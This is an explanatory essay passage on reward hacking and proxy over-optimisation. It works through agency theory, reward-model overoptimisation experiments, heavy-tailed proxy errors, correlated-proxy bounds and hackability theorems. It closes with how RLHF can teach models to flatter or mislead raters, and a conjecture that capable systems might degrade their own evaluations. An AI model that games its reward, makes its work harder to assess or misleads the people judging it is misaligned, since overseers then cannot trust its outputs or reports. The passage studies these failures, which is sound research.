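The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that research on agency problems does not support these fears. He argues that losses from poor delegation should grow roughly in line with the value of the activity. If agents help us to do twice as much, we should expect to lose about twice as much, which still leaves us better off. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet their models typically predict modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and doubts that more capable advisers would leave the child worse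 off. He puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is different.

The models assume a very capable agent, but almost always a capable principal as well. Economists have published very few models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which keeps the losses small.

Suppose a developer knows of one activity, which raises both the proxy and the true objective by 1 per unit. The developer sets b = 1 and expects 1 unit of value. The system then discovers a second activity, which raises the proxy by 2 per unit but lowers the true objective by 1. It does 1 unit of the first activity and 2 of the second, so the true objective changes by 1 − 2 = −1. A developer who knew about the second activity would set b to zero and lose nothing. Hanson's proportional losses are reasonable if greater capability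 leaves the angle between the proxy and the true objective unchanged, but they need not hold if greater capability reveals harmful ways to raise the proxy.

This does not show that Christiano is right. An economic model can't be used to predict which harmful actions a future system will find or whether its developers will anticipate them. Small changes in a model's assumptions can change its conclusions, so results about workers may not apply to AI. The young monarch can rely on courts, rival advisers and custom, and how well AI systems turn out may depend on whether similar institutions can restrain them.

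Hanson and Christiano also mean different things by a loss. Economists measure agency rents, the extra benefit an agent gains because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. Christiano has since said that his scenario does not require unusually large rents and that AI would probably still make people richer in absolute terms, unless it led to conflict. He worries that AI systems could gain enough from ordinary rents to leave people with a small share of influence over the future. Agency models estimate what an agent can gain from a task, but not what it will do with those gains.

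## Why can optimising a useful proxy harder make the outcome worse?

In the earlier gaming example, a weak reward helped the principal but a strong one did harm. Similarly, as an AI system is trained harder on a proxy, its performance on the true objective can rise and then fall. Researchers can see this only if they also measure the true objective. Human judgements are the obvious measure, but collecting enough of them is expensive.

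In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true objective. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score at first rose with the proxy score and later fell.

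### The over-optimisation curves

The experiment used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training described earlier, adjusts the model.

KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty, measures how far either method moves behaviour from its starting point. To calculate it, take each answer that the optimised system might give, find how many times more likely that answer has become, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. For best-of-n sampling the result is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000. With d = √KL, and the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

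best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α represents the initial benefit of optimisation, and β the damage that builds up later. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

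One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored a sponge highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy scored a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Single questions do not follow the average curve closely, and the proxy's top answer out of 30,000, a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows that it is an imperfect stand-in for people. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

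Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tested only these two sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. They warned that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

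### What later experiments added

The original experiment used GPT-3 models, but the same pattern has appeared with newer models and other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true objective, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar decline when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In its medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In its science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

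Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of data limits useful optimisation, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons available to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. The smaller of the two terms determines the gain. When K is small, more data hardly helps, and when M is small, there is little to gain from more optimisation.

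The best gold scores closely fitted √log M as the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

Retraining the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over repeated rounds of retraining, though the improvement began to level off after about three.

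### The same curve in agency theory

The best-of-n formula can be derived from the economic model. The derivation here is an illustration and does not come from Gao and colleagues. Let a₁ and a₂ measure how far two features of a system's behaviour, such as how much it explains and how much it flatters, are from their usual levels. Before optimisation, they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, I). The proxy is g·a, and training subtracts a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from this reference distribution.

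The best distribution under this penalty is the original one with each behaviour's probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(g·a/λ). This shifts the mean of a normal distribution without changing its spread, so the optimised behaviour follows N(g/λ, I). The worker in the economic model chose a = b × g, so 1/λ corresponds to b, and weakening the KL penalty has the same effect as raising a bonus.

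The KL divergence is now ½|g/λ|², so the average behaviour is an arrow of length √2·d in the direction of g. Suppose the true objective is f·a − ½|a|², which means that departures from usual behaviour do harm that grows with their square. Apart from a constant, its average value is

√2·|f|·cos θ·d − d²

where θ is the angle between f and g. This is the best-of-n formula, with α = √2·|f|·cos θ and β = 1. A smaller angle gives a faster rise and a later peak. With f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), the formula reproduces the earlier surplus curve, b − 2.5b².

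Without the squared term, the true objective is f·a and its average value is √2·|f|·cos θ·d, which rises with d whenever f·g is above zero. In this setting, cos θ is the correlation between the proxy and f·a under the reference behaviour. For f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), the correlation is only 0.45, but more optimisation still always helps.

A developer does not pay for a system's effort, so the squared term can't represent the cost of effort here. The outcome actually gets worse only if the departures from usual behaviour themselves do harm, for example by making answers harder to read. The derivation also applies to training with a KL penalty, whereas Gao and colleagues found the quadratic curve in best-of-n sampling, so the shared formula does not prove that the two results have the same cause.

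### What does a decline require?

An imperfect correlation between the proxy and the true objective is not enough to make the objective fall as optimisation continues. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy are then, on average, 2 points above the mean in true quality. However high the score, half of any further gain in the proxy is, on average, a real improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of this kind could not explain the decline they observed.

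*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to errors that are related to quality. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, selecting for ever higher scores still raises quality without limit, even though the correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs falls to zero. A weak correlation among the highest-scoring outputs therefore does not prove that optimisation has gone too far.

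The true objective also cannot fall if the proxy is always the best estimate that the evidence allows. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the proxy is the average true reward of each answer given the comparisons. The optimised system's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy score, so the gain levels off when the data runs out instead of falling. A decline means that the proxy overrates the outputs that optimisation makes more common, which can happen for several reasons.

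Optimising a useful proxy harder can make the outcome worse because of a side cost, like the squared term in the derivation, or a limited resource. Suppose an answer can have at most 300 words, and the proxy gives 1 point for each useful word and 2 for each word of flattery. The system starts with 100 useful words and 50 of flattery. Training might first lengthen both parts to 150 words, which makes the answer more useful. After that, every extra word of flattery must replace a useful one, so the true objective falls even though flattery does no direct harm. As Gao and colleagues note, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found very similar curves in simple simulations where the proxy omitted part of the true objective.

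The proxy's errors may also be concentrated in extreme outputs. Suppose the quality of a system's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy measures quality perfectly except in one answer in 1,000, which contains a flaw that adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its proxy score, whatever its quality. The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling.

| Candidates, n | Chance that none has the flaw | Average quality of the chosen answer |
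|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | About 0 |

The proxy usually picks the best answer from up to 100 candidates, but from 10,000 it almost always picks a flawed one, whose quality is no better than average. If flawed answers were also 3 points worse than average, the curve would end at −3. A developer who checked 100 ordinary answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no flaw and concluding that the proxy was perfect.

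*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, the true objective in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The harm from optimising a proxy depends on which outputs it misjudges, as well as on the size of its errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of optimisation on a system with five possible outputs and an initial true reward of about 0.31. With a proxy that overrated rare, bad outputs, the true reward rose to about 0.67 as optimisation increased, then fell to 0.40. Another proxy had the same maximum error, but on an output that was already common. Even a more restricted form of optimisation against this proxy reduced the true reward to 0.04.

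### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can contain extreme errors depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this rate affects whether extreme optimisation of a measure is useful, useless or harmful. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

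*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from its original policy, while being no more useful than before. It does this by very rarely producing an output whose proxy score is far too high.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a billion. If a system produces such errors in 1% of its outputs instead, its average proxy score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Producing errors above a million in just one output in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10. The KL divergence is then about 0.0003, and nearly every output is as good or bad as before. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average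 error by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimised system grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that useless high-scoring systems exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails, using 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. They could not search every input, so more extreme errors may exist.

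If reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make answers worse. Gao and colleagues likewise thought the decline came mainly from unusual outputs. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length after extra words stop helping. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) supports this account, finding that over-optimisation under standard methods came with a sharp rise in responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

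A proxy's errors can average zero at every level of quality and still make high scores misleading. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than 1 point from the average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. A score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a large positive error than from an excellent one.

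Heavier-tailed errors do not always make the outcome worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case where large errors occur mainly in poor outputs, so selecting for high scores drives the true objective to its minimum. In that case, the true objective falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

### A correlation that breaks

Developers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the behaviour they have seen or imagined. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this observation to define reward hacking relative to a base policy, a way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

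The second condition is stricter than over-optimisation. If a system's true score rises from 20 to 31 and then falls to 28, training has gone past the best point. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because the system still scores higher than it did at the start.

In one simulation, a few autonomous cars try to improve traffic on a motorway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on total commuting time. When all the cars drive as people usually do, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But when the autonomous cars are optimised for speed, they block the slip roads. This raises the average speed because traffic on the motorway moves freely, while the cars behind the blockage never arrive.

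A proxy's correlation with the outcome can depend heavily on the base policy. With f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), the correlation was 0.45 when both activities varied equally. If gaming is rare under the base policy, so that a₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the correlation rises to 0.98.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

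Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the base policy. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. At r = 0.5, the same proxy gain guarantees only about 0.07.

Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an action's probability rises from one in a million under the base policy to 1%, it adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 0.09 to the KL divergence.

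The tests covered five simulated settings. The table compares the true reward of the base policy with that of systems trained on the proxy, with and without a chi-squared penalty. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
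| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy. The results with a penalty are probably better than a developer would get in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess that strength.

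The results also depended on what the penalty compares. In glucose control, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in individual actions did not improve on the base policy in this task. The penalty in the table also counts how often the system reaches each situation, so it penalises the drift. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and the chi-squared version scored only slightly higher than the usual KL penalty (16.94 compared with 16.81).

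Knowing the correlation r between a proxy and the true reward does not identify the true reward, because many different proxies can have the same correlation with it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore trains a system to do as well as possible under the worst proxy with a given correlation. It reports better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

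## Must every incomplete evaluation distort behaviour?

The experiments on over-optimisation tested particular proxies, so they cannot show whether a better proxy would have avoided the decline. Several researchers have tried to prove general results about incomplete evaluations. How much each theorem shows depends on its assumptions about the task, the system and the evaluation.

### Leaving out part of what matters

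Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The true objective, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
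- The proxy rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the others, and the robot keeps raising it as far as it can.

Unlike a worker, this robot has no cost of effort, so only the limit on resources stops it.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and score higher.

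This is not always a bad outcome. In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows three points on one possible path, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

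| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true objective rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below its starting value. But a system that started with 3 units of each attribute, worth 12 in total, would end up better than it began, because the minimum of zero limits the harm the omissions can do.

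Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the true objective eventually falls below any given level. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, the second condition requires that for every level u, the set of feasible states with U ≥ u is compact, meaning it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity.

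The proof starts with all the feasible states worth at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy, which gives a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore ends up in a state worth less than u.

Without the second condition, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. Suppose two attributes share a fixed budget, and a unit of the first is worth 2 while a unit of the second is worth 1. If the proxy includes only the first, every unit the robot moves from the second to the first adds 1 to the true objective. The true objective declines only if this trade-off gets worse as the robot continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it, relative to the resources it uses.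 They show that the second condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that value and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and the resources needed for another unit never approach zero.

The decline also disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, because any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. This is hard to arrange, since the robot would have to avoid changing attributes that nobody has told it about.

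The person can also revise the proxy as the robot works. This does not guarantee a better outcome if the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. If the robot never wastes resources like this, the person can improve the outcome by always naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity and revising the list before the robot has changed the world too much. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the person should name those two. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should switch the robot off.

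### When two reward functions disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any improvement in the proxy could make the outcome worse. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

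J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is better, but it never reverses their order.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1, 1). A proxy of (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy of (1, 1, 0) is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also be safe. If the true rewards are (1, 1.5, 2), a proxy of (1, 1, 1) is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

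These safe cases depend on the robot never acting at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy (1, 1, 0) scores them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy and the true reward are now a hackable pair.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that J is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions usually counting for less. The reward function supplies the weights, so it can be drawn as an arrow, like f and g. If two arrows point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises J under one reward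 function and lowers it under the other.

For example, let the true objective be f = (1, 1) and the proxy be g = (1, 1.1), where the numbers are the weights on two activities. Doing 1 unit less of the first activity and 0.95 units more of the second raises the proxy by 0.045 and lowers the true objective by 0.05. The pair is unhackable only if no such change is possible, but one is always possible when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that from some policy there is room for small steps in every direction.

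Restricting the robot to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, does not help, because both restrictions still leave the robot this room. If the robot must instead choose from a fixed, finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy exists that is not just a copy of the true ranking. They imagine gradually changing the true reward function until it reverses the order of two policies. Before the reversal, some pair of policies must tie, and stopping at the tie gives an unhackable proxy.

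*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that rules out lists of only two policies. With two, any proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. The paper also studies systems that plan using an imperfect model of their environment. Such a system can rank the worse of two policies higher even if its reward function is exactly right.

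Language models choose words according to probabilities that training adjusts in small steps, so the result about all policies is more relevant to them than the one about fixed lists. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task can't be a fully safe substitute for a person's broader values. They also acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts cases in which the proxy gives a low score to a wonderful outcome that training is unlikely to produce, such as a dishwashing robot discovering a solution to climate change. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues instead compares the optimised system with a base policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict.

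Hackability also doesn't measure the size of the loss. The proxy g = (1, 1.1) is hackable, but by the earlier cos²θ formula it still yields 99.8% of the first-best surplus.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. Their preprint claims that any optimised system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover, regardless of the training method. It rests on five axioms:

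1. The quality of the system's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The system responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited amount of effort to divide between the dimensions.
5. When the system uses several tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

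Wang and Huang also assume diminishing returns to effort. Let f now be the value to the principal of one unit of quality on a dimension, and g the reward that the evaluation gives for it. The system behaves as if each unit of quality were worth

λg + (1 − λ)f if the evaluation covers the dimension

(1 − λ)f if it does not

Here λ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's objective, drives the system's behaviour. The (1 − λ)f term plays a similar role to the worker's own motive for unmeasured work in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

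Their Proposition 1 states that uncovered dimensions get less effort than in the first best, unless their first-best effort is already zero, and that this leaves the principal worse off. The system's weight on each uncovered dimension is 1 − λ times the true weight. Its weight on each covered dimension is a larger multiple of the true weight because g is positive. Since total effort is fixed, the system moves some of it from the uncovered dimensions to the covered ones.

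Wang and Huang then argue that tools make this worse. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can check five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. Coverage shrinks towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They predict that giving the same model more tools will lower its quality on unevaluated dimensions, and propose experiments to test this.

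### Checking the preprint's claims

Proposition 1 is correct for an evaluation that rewards some dimensions and ignores the rest, but the axioms allow other kinds of evaluation. The checks below are not in the preprint and assume that quality on each dimension is the square root of effort.

Suppose quality has three equally valuable dimensions and the evaluation is a single score equal to their sum. The evaluation has one dimension and quality has three, so Axiom 2 holds. A system with 3 units of effort gets the highest score, 3, by putting 1 unit into each dimension. Dividing the effort into 2, 1 and 0 units would reduce the score to 2.41. The equal split is also the first best, so the evaluation does not distort behaviour.

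Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that a single score could cover everything. They reply that one score gives feedback in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But the true objective is also a single number, and a system that maximises it cannot neglect a valuable dimension. Their proof excludes this case by assuming that the evaluation gives no reward for the uncovered dimensions. In practice, nobody may know how to build a score that matches the true objective of a complex task. The difficulty is giving every dimension the right weight. The angle between f and g measures how well an evaluation does this, so an evaluation that covers every dimension will still distort behaviour if it weights them wrongly.

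The preprint also claims that if effort produces quality in the same way on every dimension, a dimension rewarded above its true weight gets more effort than in the first best. In a counterexample, λ = 0.5, three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, and quality is proportional to the square root of effort. The effort on each dimension is then proportional to the square of the system's weight on it.

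| Dimension | Reward, g | System's weight | Share of effort | First-best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.1 | 12% | 33% |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| Third | None | 0.5 | 2% | 33% |

The evaluation rewards the first dimension above its true weight, but that dimension gets only about a third of its first-best effort because the second is rewarded so much more. Raising a reward attracts effort only if the reward rises relative to the others. The principal gets 82% of the first-best value. Because the amount of effort is fixed here, this share is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the system's weights, not the cosine squared.

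The claim about tools has a similar weakness, because the loss need not grow even if coverage shrinks. The table gives the loss as a share of first-best value when all dimensions have a true weight of 1 and λ is again 0.5. In the middle column, the reward on each covered dimension is 1. In the last column, the total reward stays the same as coverage shrinks, so the reward on each remaining dimension rises.

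| Coverage | Loss with fixed rewards | Loss with concentrated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

With fixed rewards, the loss almost disappears at low coverage, because the evaluation hardly influences the system and the (1 − λ)f term determines nearly all of its effort. This result is reassuring only if the system's other motives match the principal's. With concentrated rewards, the loss keeps growing, as Wang and Huang expect. A developer who gives a system more tools therefore needs to consider how strongly the evaluation rewards the few things it still checks.

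Wang and Huang also suggest that a sufficiently capable system would start to degrade the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. The system would put all its effort into the task until its capability passed a threshold, after which further effort on the task would bring such small returns that it would gain more by making the evaluation less accurate. The principal could then be worse off with a more capable system. They present both the threshold and this decline as conjectures. Their argument depends on how quickly the returns to manipulation grow with capability, and they have not proved that the net benefit of manipulation behaves as required.

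### Capability and severity

A distorted evaluation may produce a mediocre result or a disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when the result would be catastrophic. Its theorems concern consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that led to them.

In Marklund and colleagues' account, the danger comes from pursuing the wrong objective competently. They compare two ways of acting without useful information. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which achieves nothing but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that the first result is much better than the second, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold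 between the two.

Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if a highly capable system is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p

The quantity p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the average result of maximising an arbitrary reward gets closer to zero. It roughly measures the information needed to identify one safe outcome. D is divided by p because the system may be unable to reach that outcome, so the proxy must also identify alternatives, about 1/p in total.

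For example, if the safety threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary reward leads to a value of 0.001 (including an allowance for its variation), D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so getting this much information from choices alone would take at least 4 billion comparisons. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, and other sources, such as written text, may supply information much faster.

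Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent needs far more information, possibly terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome in full can take far more information than identifying a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying one takes about 10 bits. The terabyte figure would therefore apply only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

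The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. An extension allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, so the proxy only has to identify safe groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument seems less convincing for broad groups. A capable system could almost always find some way to keep a city's electricity on, and if all those ways were equally good, p would be close to 1 and the requirement would be small.

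Another theorem, on systems with limited capability, shows that under a mild condition some combination of proxy and limit on optimisation does better than the untrained robot, however little information the designer can supply. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law, and it matches the rise and fall in the over-optimisation experiments. In this model, greater capability can turn a useful system into a catastrophic one while the proxy stays the same, whereas Hanson expected proportional losses.

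These results apply to a system that knows its environment and maximises a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. A designer who keeps correcting the proxy may need to supply much less information at the start. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to a system that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further training, since such a system may not be maximising any outcome.

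### How large is the distortion?

Almost any error in the relative weights of an evaluation turns g away from f, so some distortion is normal, but the theorems do not show that it is always large. A slight error in the weights may reduce the task's value by a fraction of a per cent, while omitting something that can deteriorate without limit may eventually do more harm than the whole task is worth. The size of the distortion depends on how well the measure matches the true objective, how far the omitted parts of the task can deteriorate, and how hard the system optimises.

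## What do models learn when the reward is someone's approval?

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. The developers want correct and useful answers, but this training rewards answers that people approve of, or that a model predicts they would approve of. Approval is therefore a proxy for correctness and usefulness, and how good a proxy it is depends on what the people judging the answers can see and check.

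### From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices into a reward in three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, usually on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
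3. Developers train the language model on these scores, usually with a KL penalty.

Training can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the more flattering of two otherwise identical answers. The formula then gives the two answers scores that differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/λ). A model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the flattering one 60% of the time at λ = 1, but 98% at λ = 0.1.

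*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what the developer wants, what human raters approve and what the reward model predicts they will approve. The over-optimisation experiments mostly concerned errors in the reward model, which people can often spot by reading the outputs. Errors in the raters' judgement are harder to notice, because the same people may also check the finished model.

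### What do raters reward?

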